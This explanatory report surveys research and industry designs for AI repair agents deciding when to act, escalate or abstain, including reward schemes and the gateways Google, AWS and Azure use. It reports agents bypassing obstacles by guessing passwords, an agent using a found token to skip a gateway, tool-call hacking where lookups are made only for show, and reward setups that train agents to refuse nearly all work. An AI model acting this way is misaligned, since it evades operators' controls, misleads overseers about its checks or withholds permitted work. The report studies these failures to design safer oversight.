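Agents may act too readily because of how developers train them. Developers usually reward coding agents for finishing tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Knowing When to Stop* that this teaches agents to carry on when they should stop. The researchers put obstacles into 102 software repair tasks, such as a source folder that only an administrator can change. When a task needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to see this in 98.6% of runs. In 33.5%, they kept trying until they hit a limit, usually the 80-step limit. The experiment did not compare differently trained models, so it can't confirm the cause. But it suggests that noticing an obstacle and stopping for it are separate skills, and developers could reward stopping directly.

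### A cap on harmful repairs

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (July 2026) applies this idea to operations. Its policy can choose one of the available repairs, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. It learns from a log of past decisions because trying unfamiliar repairs on a live system could cause outages.

The reward $r$ is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or a handover, and negative for a failed repair. A separate cost $c$ counts false remediations, which are repairs that fail or make the incident worse. The policy $\pi$ should solve

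$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \epsilon$$

where $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight and $\epsilon$ is a cap that the operator chooses. Training puts a price on false remediation, which rises while the rate is above the cap and falls while it is below. The trained policy then handles each decision in four steps:

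1. It estimates three risks for every candidate repair: blast radius, irreversibility (one minus the estimated reversibility) and uncertainty about the outcome.
2. It rejects a repair if any one of the three exceeds its limit.
3. It ranks the remaining repairs by expected value, partly from the results of the eight most similar past incidents.
4. It carries out the best repair only if that looks better than escalating, given the workload of the engineers on call, the importance of the service and the confidence of the diagnosis.

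The paper compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. A policy based only on the chance of success would rate them equally.

Separate limits for each risk matter for an action such as deleting an old backup, which might have a blast radius of 0.05, an irreversibility of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The average is a moderate 0.36, but the action would fail any sensible limit on irreversibility. The cache example doesn't show why separate limits are needed, because clearing the cache is safer on both measures and any combined risk score would favour it too.

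### What the cap achieved

The researchers tested the policy on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services. They caused faults of 11 kinds, each in a single service, and built a dataset of 8,320 decision records from 1,664 events. The policy learned from the decisions of a simulated operator rather than those of real engineers. The operator usually favoured suitable repairs but included 25% random exploration, and it escalated more often when the diagnosis was uncertain.

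The table compares the policy at three caps with a runbook, a fixed list that assigns a repair to each type of fault. The last column shows the runbook's calculated rate of false remediation if it had handed over the same share of decisions as the policy, randomly chosen, to people who never made a harmful repair.

| | Handed over | Resolved, by the agent or a person | False remediation | Runbook with random handovers |
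|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0% | 76.1% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Policy, cap of 20% | 18.4% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| Policy, cap of 10% | 36.5% | 78.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Policy, cap of 5% | 48.2% | 80.3% | 7.8% | 9.5% |

The paper highlights the cap of 10%, which cut false remediation by 39% and raised success by 2.5 percentage points. Random handovers would have achieved almost the same reduction if the false remediation rate covers all decisions, as the formula for the cap suggests. If it covers only repairs that the agent carried out, random handovers would have left it at 18.3%, and the reduction would be due to the policy choosing well which cases to hand over.

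The gain in success is also hard to interpret because an incident fixed by a person counts as a success. If engineers resolved every incident that the policy handed over, the policy itself resolved only 42.1% of all cases, or about two thirds of those it kept. The paper doesn't report how many successes came from engineers and how many from the policy.

The policy compares more favourably with other learned policies. When the researchers adjusted each method to hand over about 34% of decisions, this policy's false remediation rate was 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for four alternatives. Since all the methods handed over about the same share, this policy must have been better at selecting which cases to hand over.

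The rate exceeded the cap, reaching 7.8% with a cap of 5% and 11.2% with a cap of 10%. The paper calls the cap a hard requirement but acknowledges that the cap is not formally guaranteed. The published algorithm also measures the excess on logged decisions, which the policy can't change, so it is unclear how the penalty for exceeding the cap affects what the policy learns.

The policy hands over less often when engineers are busy, which could be dangerous on shared infrastructure. It hands over 27.8% of decisions at an on-call load of 0.5 and only 2.8% at a load of 0.8. Handing over less saves engineers' time for the hardest cases. But a failing shared database can set off many alerts at once and keep every engineer busy, so the policy might act alone most often when a mistake would affect the most teams.

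### Agreement is not coverage

Five models predict whether a repair will resolve the incident, partly resolve it or do harm. The uncertainty estimate is the average distance between their predictions and the mean prediction. It is high when the case looks unfamiliar, but it does not measure gaps in the dependency graph.

All five models learn from the same logs. Suppose the logs contain hundreds of afternoon restarts of the shop's database, and the main measurements recovered within 60 seconds each time. The models will all predict that another restart is safe. If the billing job appears in neither the graph nor the logs, they will all be wrong, and the uncertainty score will still be low.

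The researchers tested the policy with wrong diagnoses by replacing the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents, and false remediation rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. They did not test it with edges deleted from the graph. They report only how often the policy escalated, so it is unknown whether it learned to use "wait" to gather evidence.

### Learning to defer

An older line of research, called learning to defer, studies a simpler choice. A program receives a case and either answers it or passes it to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. A basic version of the loss is

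$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program answers correctly} \\ 1 & \text{if the program answers wrongly} \\ c(x) & \text{if the program defers} \end{cases}$$

where the cost $c(x)$ can include the expert's time and the chance that the expert is wrong about case $x$. The program therefore shouldn't defer merely because it is unsure. If an agent misjudges 30% of network faults and the engineer on call misjudges 50%, the agent should keep them. It should hand over database faults if it misjudges 10% and the engineer 2%, unless the engineer's time costs more than the difference is worth.

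This loss is hard to train on directly because a small change to a model usually leaves its number of mistakes the same, so the loss doesn't show which changes would improve the model. Researchers use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it also minimises the real one. Mozannar and Sontag gave such a proof in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), but it assumes a model that can represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a surrogate that finds an error-free division of work if the available models allow one, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for losses with both guarantees.

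For incidents, the data is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. The program has to learn how well the expert would handle each kind of case, but once an agent has restarted a database, nobody can observe what the engineer would have done instead. The basic formulation also allows only one decision per case, whereas an operations agent can look up the dependents before deciding.

### Language models and the cost of being wrong

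*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests how language models make this choice. It uses the rule given earlier for asking questions, which compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of escalating. Given the shop's costs for a handover and a harmful restart, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 95% sure that the restart will do no harm.

Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on them or escalate. The prompt stated how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-mini escalated less than half the time once the stated accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so an operator who switches models may get very different behaviour.

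The researchers then made a wrong action four times as expensive as escalating and counted how often the models made the cheaper choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculate the expected cost, it chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including film recommendations, which were not in the training data. However, the model only had to read an accuracy figure from the prompt and do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio. An operations agent with similar training might make up a coverage figure for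 a dependency record that has none, and its calculation would still look sound.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about a small model that can pass a task to a larger one midway. It proves a limit on the excess cost that depends on how well calibrated the small model's confidence is. Confident mistakes are the main danger because they never trigger a handover.

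### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without worked examples. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had a model produce several answers to each factual question, scored them, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for "I don't know" varied between experiments. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. Some of the shares are calculated from the published scores.

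| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

If abstaining scores no better than a mistake, the model stops abstaining. Many repair benchmarks score handovers in just this way.

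Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because their main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduces correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6 points. The higher reward is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wrongly restarting a shared database could easily do that much harm, so a developer shouldn't copy the neutral reward without first estimating the harm and benefit of the agent's actions. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, based on how the other attempts at the same question turned out. This method beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

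### Rewards for useful questions

A good question has to come at the right time and bring out the missing fact. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two separately. The score for a question is

$$IG = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without the reply})$$

where $P(y^*)$ is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. A vague question brings a vague reply, which barely changes the probability and earns almost nothing. The model also gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one.

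One study trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about financial tables. Answer quality, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.312 when the untrained model answered directly and 0.177 when it always asked first. The trained model scored 0.795. It asked clarifying questions for 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. Because 16% of the queries were ambiguous, about three in five of its questions were unnecessary.

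Both rewards contributed. When trained without the bonus for good timing, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries. It still asked about 76.3% when trained without the score for useful replies, but its answers were worse. A developer could score a dependency lookup the same way, by comparing how likely a fixed model is to choose the right repair with and without the dependency record.

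The agent also needs to ask someone who can answer. For a question about dependencies, that is usually the owner of the dependent system. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask about vague software bug reports, rewarding questions that were relevant and that a user could realistically answer. A coding agent given the replies solved 36.8% of the problems, as many as with GPT-5's questions, although the small model asked 3.0 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 5.1. *SpeakRL* (2025) has a language model grade the questions instead, which needs less preparation but could reward questions that only sound useful.

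### A reward for finding gaps that matter

None of these studies trained an agent to notice that a dependency record is incomplete, but some of the infrastructure for such training exists. *E2E-REME* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that repairs microservices. Clark and colleagues want to turn SREGym into a training environment. Tian and colleagues suggest using SRE-Marathon's measurements as training goals because the measurements come from system data rather than a model's assessment.

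A reward for this task could be

$$R = gG - D - cT - kN$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the agent finds a missing dependency that changes which action is best, and $g$ is the credit for finding it. $D$ is the collateral damage, $T$ is the length of the outage in minutes, and $c$ is the penalty per minute. $N$ is 1 if the agent hands over a fault it could have repaired safely, and $k$ is the penalty for doing so.

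To calculate $G$, the developer starts with a test system whose dependencies are all known and deletes some of them from the record the agent sees. The agent earns credit only for finding the deleted dependencies. Otherwise it could collect rewards for trivial discoveries, or delete an entry itself and then "find" it.

Suppose the shop's record shows no dependents that a restart would harm, but in some training cases the record omits the reporting job, and a restart then does 200,000 of damage. The outage costs 500 a minute. A restart takes two minutes and a handover takes twenty. Reading the record takes two minutes, and checking the database's open connections takes three more and always reveals the missing job. If the agent finds the job, it hands over. Let $g$ be 1,000 and $k$ be 2,000.

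| What the agent does | Reward if the job is missing from the record | Reward if nothing is missing | Average if 1.4% of cases have the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts at once | −201,000 | −1,000 | −3,800 |
| Reads the record, then restarts | −202,000 | −2,000 | −4,800 |
| Hands over at once | −10,000 | −12,000 | −11,972 |
| Reads the record and checks connections | −11,500 | −3,500 | −3,612 |

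The thorough check is best on average, but only by 188. The agent would need to practise on well over 10,000 incidents before this advantage stood out from chance variation in how many losses of 200,000 occur. A developer can speed up the learning by planting the gap in, say, 20% of cases. The thorough check then averages −5,100 and an immediate restart −41,000. But the agent will learn to expect danger in one of every five cases with a clean record, so the developer has to adjust the agent's risk estimates before using it on a real system.

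The credit $g$ should stay small because a useful discovery already raises the agent's reward by helping it avoid damage. If $g$ were 50,000, the agent would gain from long searches even when a quick handover would be better for the shop.

### Lookups for show

The reward above is for a discovery, not for the lookup itself. If every lookup earned 2,000, an agent that read the record and then restarted the database regardless would outscore one that restarted it at once. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking, where an agent makes the tool calls that earn a reward but its reasoning doesn't depend on what they return.

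They worked with agents that answer questions by searching several sources. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. The training software then swaps the cited text for something irrelevant and measures the effect:

$$R_{pt} = s\,(q' - q)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the agent calls the original results helpful, $q'$ is the same probability after the swap, and $s$ is −1. An agent that uses the text should be less likely to call the new text helpful, which earns a positive reward. If the agent had rejected the original results, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage instead and sets $s$ to +1.

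With access to the same tools, the trained agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on one test and 78.0% on another, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for an agent trained only on format and final answers. The method includes other rewards, so the gains can't all be attributed to the swaps. The swaps also test what the agent declares about the evidence, so an operations agent might learn to declare a record helpful and still carry out the restart it had planned.

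Testing the action is safer. A developer can change only the dependency map and keep the alert, the fault and all other measurements the same.

| Map that the agent sees | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|
| Full coverage, no dependents at risk | Restarts the database |
| Reporting depends on the database | Pauses reporting first, or hands over |
| The map doesn't cover the database | Checks open connections |
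| One extra service, unrelated to the database | Restarts the database |

If the agent restarts the database in 18 of 20 runs with the first map and in 17 of 20 with the second, it reads the map but ignores it. An agent that hands over every time would also behave the same with both maps, so the developer has to check which action the agent takes as well as whether the action changes. The last row detects an agent that becomes cautious whenever the map gets longer.

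A developer can test an agent by changing only the map, but training usually requires changing the system too. If reporting breaks after every restart, whatever the map shows, the agent will correctly learn that the map contains no information and stop using it.

### Handing over everything

An agent can also avoid all damage by never acting. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sensible-looking reward can train a model to do this. The model received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, on a mix of easy and hard questions where answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering an easy question fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

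The hard questions had taught the model to abstain in general. Normally, a second term in training pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but here both forces contain the same factor,

$$\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the probability of answering. At a probability of 50% the factor is 0.25, and at 0.1% it is about 0.001. The less the model answers, the weaker both the reward for answering and the pull back become. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, because the model makes fewer mistakes, so a developer who watches only that curve sees steady progress.

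A common training method can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent hands over in seven of eight attempts, scoring 0 each time, and in the eighth it causes the loss of a night of billing and scores −20. The eighth attempt's adjusted score is −2.65. If the agent had instead caused a brief slowdown and scored −1, the adjusted score would be the same, so the agent would learn the same lesson from both.

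The researchers recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with a score that rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the operator sets the confidence level below which the model abstains. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 98% of the easy questions, with 94% accuracy. An operations agent could likewise report the probability that a restart will do harm, and the operator could compare it with the break-even point for that service. If the cost of an outage changed, the operator would adjust the threshold without retraining the agent. But the agent has to carry out many harmful restarts to learn these probabilities, so this training is only acceptable on a test system.

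The collapse is not inevitable. Wei and colleagues used a similar reward and their model did not collapse, while Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of questions likely to cause it. In Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run, the model recovered after more than 6,000 steps. But incident training could have a similar mix if developers include many dangerous cases to teach caution.

### Training or a fixed rule

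An operator can instead have a program fetch the dependency record before every repair and refuse to run the repair without it. This needs no training, works with any model and leaves a log that people can check. The agent can't skip the lookup, but it can ignore the result, so this rule may lead to lookups done only for show, as a poorly designed reward would. The program has to act on the result too, for example by blocking a restart if a dependent system listed in the record is busy.

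Simple additions to an agent can have large effects. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for escalating to a person, the share of runs that used up their step budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Improper attempts to get round an obstacle, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. The tool barely helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, the researchers added a program that recognised signs of an obstacle and prompted the agent to review what it could still do. Once the researchers had removed the obstacles, the model completed 21.8% of tasks with the program and 7.6% without it.

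These additions did less to improve the quality of the handover. Nearly all the reports named the obstacle and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% only partly described its progress and checks. An engineer taking over a half-finished database repair needs that information most. Rewarding complete reports during training might help, as might a form with required fields.

A rule is also only as reliable as whatever applies it. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes a new safety rule after each incident an agent causes. Without these rules, incidents recurred much more often. But the agent judges whether a rule applies, and *AIR* warns that this judgment may become less reliable in complex tasks. A separate program should therefore apply rules about dependencies wherever possible.

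*AOI* (2026) combines the two approaches. It turns failed investigations into training material for a diagnostic model, while a separate component controls every change to the system. If the training goes wrong, the agent may investigate badly, but it still can't change the system without passing that component's checks.

The same division suits dependency lookups. Reading a cached record takes milliseconds, so an agent gains almost nothing by learning when to skip it, and a fixed rule is better. Training is more useful for decisions that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether to spend five minutes checking a clean record, which team to ask, and when to stop searching and hand over. A direct comparison would test the same agent with the compulsory lookup alone, the training alone, both, and neither, on incidents where some records have planted gaps.

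## How operators of large systems limit repair agents

Google already splits the work this way, with one program that analyzes an incident and another that determines whether the proposed repair may run. AWS and Microsoft sell repair agents to their cloud customers and document what the agents may do and when they need approval. The three designs share many limits but use dependency records very differently.

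### One request at Google

Papapanagiotou and colleagues use draining a cell, which sends its traffic to other sites, as an example of a repair that can be safe or dangerous. Their descriptions of the separate programs suggest the following path for such a request:

1. An alert reports errors at one site. AI Alert, the read-only group of agents described earlier, has about two minutes to collect evidence, including dependency graphs. It attaches the findings to the alert with links to the source data.
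2. AI Operator tests several explanations, concludes that the site is failing and chooses a drain.
3. AI Operator can't run the drain itself. It sends a request to Actus, the gateway for all autonomous changes, which fills in the details and produces an exact plan.
4. Actus carries out a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing. It also checks that the request belongs to an open incident, looks for other actions under way, and verifies that enough capacity remains. A global rate limit prevents too many drains at once.
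5. At a quiet hour, Actus runs the drain. At a regional traffic peak the same drain is high-risk, so Actus holds it and asks an engineer.
6. Actus checks whether the drain succeeded, and AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears.

Step 5 moves the request between two of Google's five autonomy levels. At level 0, people do all the work. At level 1, the agent investigates and an engineer makes the change. At level 2, the agent makes the change after an engineer approves it, and at level 3, it acts alone in well-defined cases. A level 4 agent would manage a whole incident, including trying another repair if the first one fails. Google places AI Operator at levels 2 and 3, but it already tries again after a failure, so the boundaries are not strict.

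An agent starts at level 2 and moves up for a particular kind of incident once its repairs have matched those confirmed by human experts often enough. That record shows whether the agent picks the right repair, but not whether the repair broke anything else. In a severe outage, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions, block new ones or withdraw permission to act alone from all agents.

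AI Alert uses the dependency graph early in this process, when it collects evidence. AI Operator can also inspect dependent jobs while it investigates. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not list a dependency lookup among the checks that Actus makes, though they require every tool to offer a dry run that predicts the blast radius. They don't explain how a dry run predicts this or which records it uses.

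This may matter little for a drain, because the main danger is that the other sites can't handle the extra traffic, and the capacity check covers that directly. Restarting the shop's database is different because spare capacity elsewhere doesn't help a billing job that loses its connection. Actus would protect billing only if the dry run predicted the interruption or the risk score was high for another reason.

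Before a rollback, an agent would also have to read the list of changes made since the faulty one, which a service graph doesn't contain. Google expects AI to multiply the number of code changes, so dozens may follow a faulty one before anybody notices the fault. Returning to the last good version would then also remove any security patches and bug fixes released since. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore recommend switching off the faulty feature or patching it instead.

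### Faster diagnosis at Google

Google reports results for two diagnostic tools, both at level 1. Incident Hypothesis gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to verify it. In A/B tests, which compare incidents with and without the tool, it shortened the mean time to mitigation by 10%. Investigation Dashboards assemble the relevant charts and run more than a hundred automatic checks written by product teams. The reported reduction in mean time to mitigation was about 44%, but only for incidents that the tool supports, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe the comparison that produced this figure.

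Neither figure shows how much dependency lookups helped, because both tools combine many kinds of evidence, such as unusual measurements, playbooks and similar past incidents. Google did not report results for a version without dependency data. The figures also don't measure collateral damage, which faster diagnosis doesn't necessarily reduce.

There is less published evidence about AI Operator, the agent that makes changes. It has run in thousands of incidents, but Google has not published its success rate or the number of requests that Actus refused or sent to a person.

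### AWS Ops Agent

AWS DevOps Agent, which AWS now calls AWS Ops Agent, could at first only recommend repairs. According to AWS's *What's new*, it gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, and this ability is off by default.

The agent builds its own map, which AWS calls a topology. AWS's *What is a DevOps Agent Topology?* names four sources:

- CloudFormation stacks, the infrastructure code that AWS uses to set up resources
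- tags, the labels that customers put on resources
- deployment pipelines, which link resources to the code that changes them
- behaviour that monitoring tools observe while the system runs

These sources cover some of each other's gaps. But if somebody set up the shop's billing server by hand and never tagged it, the first two sources would miss it, and monitoring would find it only if a tool covered that server. AWS has refreshed the map automatically for active customers since May 2026.

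AWS describes looking up dependencies as part of the agent's normal work. In its account of how the agent reasons, AWS writes that the agent uses the topology to assess the blast radius before recommending any change. During an investigation, the agent also follows links to both producers and consumers, so its search should not be limited to the direction of the calls. AWS's current feature list adds that the agent "checks that each action is safe to apply before it runs". The list does not specify what this check examines, so it could cover everything that depends on the target or only the target's own state.

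The agent can still investigate when its map is incomplete, because it can query AWS directly or use monitoring tools to examine resources that the map lacks. AWS warns in its setup advice that the agent may miss the cause of a fault if it has no access to an important account. None of these documents describes a rule that limits changes when the map is incomplete, such as refusing a restart because the map does not cover the target's callers.

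AWS's way of dividing access could produce that kind of gap. Each on-call team gets an Agent Space, which has its own map and defines the accounts the team's agent can see. AWS recommends that a team running shared databases have a space for its own infrastructure, without access to the space of every application. If the shop's database team follows this advice, its agent's map may show the database in detail but omit billing. AWS suggests tagging shared resources with the applications that use them, which helps only if someone includes billing in the database's tags. A newer feature lets a lead space coordinate an investigation across several teams, but the maps stay separate.

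AWS's agent needs a person's approval for every change. It proposes an exact operation, the target and the steps for reversing it, then pauses. According to AWS's guide, quoted in Takayama (2026), *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, once a person approves, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources, even if the customer has granted it much wider permissions. It can use only operations on a list that AWS maintains, and it will not delete resources even with approval, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials. Approval can apparently cover more than one operation, since AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Broader" as an example of a button.

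Takayama tried the feature on two demonstration faults. In one, a missing network route had cut an application's connection, and the agent restored the route after a single approval. In the other, somebody had deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the fault and correctly proposed restoring the rule, but the repair could not run because the operation wasn't on AWS's fixed list, not because of any dependency.

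### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent follows a shorter documented sequence. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* lists the steps as diagnosing the fault, identifying an action, checking permissions, executing or proposing the action, and verifying the result. None of these steps is a dependency lookup, and the page does not describe a dependency map. The agent may still discover some dependents during diagnosis, but the sequence does not require it to.

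In an example from Microsoft, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a production service. The agent proposes a restart, citing two hours of rising memory use, no new deployments, and a restart that worked last time. The message does not list the services that call this one, so the engineer who must approve or deny the restart would need to find them elsewhere. This is an illustration, and real messages may contain more.

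Microsoft allows its agent a much wider range of actions than AWS does. The agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, including one that grants permissions to others. Microsoft blocks deletions and all commands for Key Vault, its store for passwords and keys. Management locks, which prevent changes to a resource, also apply to the agent. A lock can replace a dependency record. If the shop's database team knows that many services use its database, it can lock the database without listing them. The lock would also block harmless repairs until somebody removed it.

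In Review mode, an administrator must approve every change the agent makes to Azure resources, while in Autonomous mode the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* gives Review as the default for the agent as a whole, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a customer has to change the plan's setting to follow that advice. However, the agent starts with read-only access and can't change anything until the customer or an administrator grants it more.

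Microsoft suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the repairs that engineers consistently approve. That period may be too short for shared infrastructure, because a two-week trial may not include a month-end billing run, and every restart of the database could look harmless. Consistent approval is also weak evidence that a repair is safe if the engineers approved it without seeing a list of dependents.

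The table compares the three designs as these documents describe them.

| | Google's AI Operator and Actus | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the map | Internal dependency graphs, method not described | Infrastructure code, tags, pipelines, observed behaviour | Not described |
| Dependency lookup before a change | During evidence gathering, not named among the gateway's checks | Before a recommendation, contents of the final check not described | Not among the listed steps |
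| Response to an incomplete map | Handover if the case is outside safe limits, no rule for missing dependencies | Investigation continues beyond the map, no rule for changes | Not described |
| Changes that need approval | Critical operations and requests that Actus finds risky | All | All Azure changes in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode if the agent has permission |
| Deletions | No general rule described | Refused, even with approval | Blocked |

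The limits that these companies describe most precisely cover capacity, deletions, locks, permissions and the number of simultaneous actions. A company can enforce these limits without knowing which systems depend on the one being changed. Operators chose similar remedies after the outages described earlier.

### What self-reported accounts cannot establish

Company documents are good evidence of which settings exist and what the designers intended, but not of how often a safety check catches a harmful repair. To work out that rate, an outsider would need the number of repairs the agent proposed, how many the check stopped, how many of those would have done harm, and how much damage the permitted repairs did. None of the three companies gives these figures in the documents above.

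A count of approvals alone would be ambiguous. If engineers approve 98 of the 100 requests a gateway sends them, the gateway may be too cautious, or the engineers may be approving without looking. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect people who review large amounts of AI-written code to tire and start "rubber-stamping". Engineers who review repairs could do the same, especially at night.

Documents also go out of date quickly. In a June 2026 security page, AWS stated that the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases, but two months later the tools could do so. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft's *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* stated that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval, which is no longer the default for incident response plans. An operator should test the version it runs, for example by proposing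 a restart on a test system with a known dependent missing from the map.

Takayama's trial is independent, but it covered two faults in a demonstration system and did not test whether a repair could harm another team's service.

### Where the check should sit

The main argument for putting the check in the execution layer, the software that carries out changes, is that it then applies to every person or program that requests a change. Google's tools apply the same safety rules to agents and people. In 2017, an engineer following a playbook removed too many S3 servers, and a check inside an AI agent would not have stopped that command. A check in the execution layer also keeps working when the operator replaces the model, and it runs just before the change, when its information is most current.

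A gateway works only if agents cannot bypass it. The PocketOS agent called the hosting company's API directly with a token it had found, so a gateway in front of its normal tools would not have stopped it. To prevent such bypasses, Google gives agents separate identities with no permanent access to production and grants them permissions only when needed.

AWS is trying to make such rules more reliable. On 1 December 2026 it previewed Greenlight, which lets customers write rules for their agents and uses mathematical proofs to verify that the agents will follow them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). A proof can cover situations that nobody thought to test, but it can't supply missing facts. Suppose a rule forbids restarting a database while a recorded dependent is busy, and billing depends on the database but isn't in the record. The proof would correctly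 show that a restart obeys the rule, even though the restart would make billing fail.

A gateway also evaluates only the request it receives. It can allow a restart, refuse it or send it to a person. An agent that has information about billing can propose an alternative, such as pausing the job before the restart. It can also detect that the map has no information about the database's callers and look for them before making a request.

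In the earlier cost example, noticing gaps in the record is worth more than responding better to warnings. With an instant lookup, replacing handovers with the safe step that costs 5,000 lowers the average cost per restart from 3,640 to 3,020. Most of the remaining cost comes from harmful dependencies that the record misses. If the agent also searches for gaps and so finds 90% of harmful dependencies instead of 70%, the average falls to 1,460, not counting the time for the search. At 500 a minute, a search of up to about three minutes would pay for itself.

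The CNCF opinion piece argues for this kind of knowledge and recommends a graph that also includes code changes, live measurements and operational experience. It warns that an agent with fragmented information makes plausible mistakes that reviewers fail to catch. Outdated runbooks may be worse than none because they encourage confident, wrong actions. But these warnings are also a reason not to rely on the agent, since an agent that trusts an outdated graph will make the same kind of mistake. In the benchmark runs described earlier, agents often didn't examine dependents even when they had the tools to do so.

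The choice matters less if the gateway passes its findings to the agent. Google's dry runs are meant to show the agent, the safety software and the human reviewer the likely blast radius. If the dry run shows that a restart would interrupt reporting, the agent can look for a less disruptive repair, and the gateway can still refuse the original one.

If the agent, the gateway and the reviewer all rely on the same graph, a missing edge can mislead all three. The gateway should therefore check something that doesn't come from the graph, such as the database's open connections just before a restart, and send the request to a person if it finds an unexplained connection. This check would still miss a billing job that connects only at midnight.

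For jobs like that, the gateway could require every request to include the coverage report recommended earlier, and refer the request to a person when the records don't cover the target. The CNCF piece proposes a similar record for audits, which logs each action with the version of the graph the agent saw. If the gateway requires that record before the action, people can tell when the agent skips the lookup, and the engineer who approves the restart can see what the agent did not check.

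## Building a test from incident records

A benchmark of dependency checking has to present an agent with a repair that would harm a dependent system, give it a record that may or may not show the danger, and let it act. It also needs matching cases in which the same repair is harmless, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never acting. None of the benchmarks described earlier does all of this. Incident records are a good source of cases because they describe dependencies that operators overlooked. Companies and researchers already use them to test agents, mostly on diagnosis.

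### How Google grades its agents

After an incident at Google, evidence of what the responders did is scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a program called IRM-Analyzer that assembles this evidence into a timeline of the actions the engineers took, the tools they used and the explanations they considered. Google uses these timelines to build a collection of incidents with gold, silver or bronze labels. Human experts have verified the gold labels. Silver labels come from programs and must reach a minimum quality when Google compares them with gold labels. Bronze labels come from rough automatic rules.

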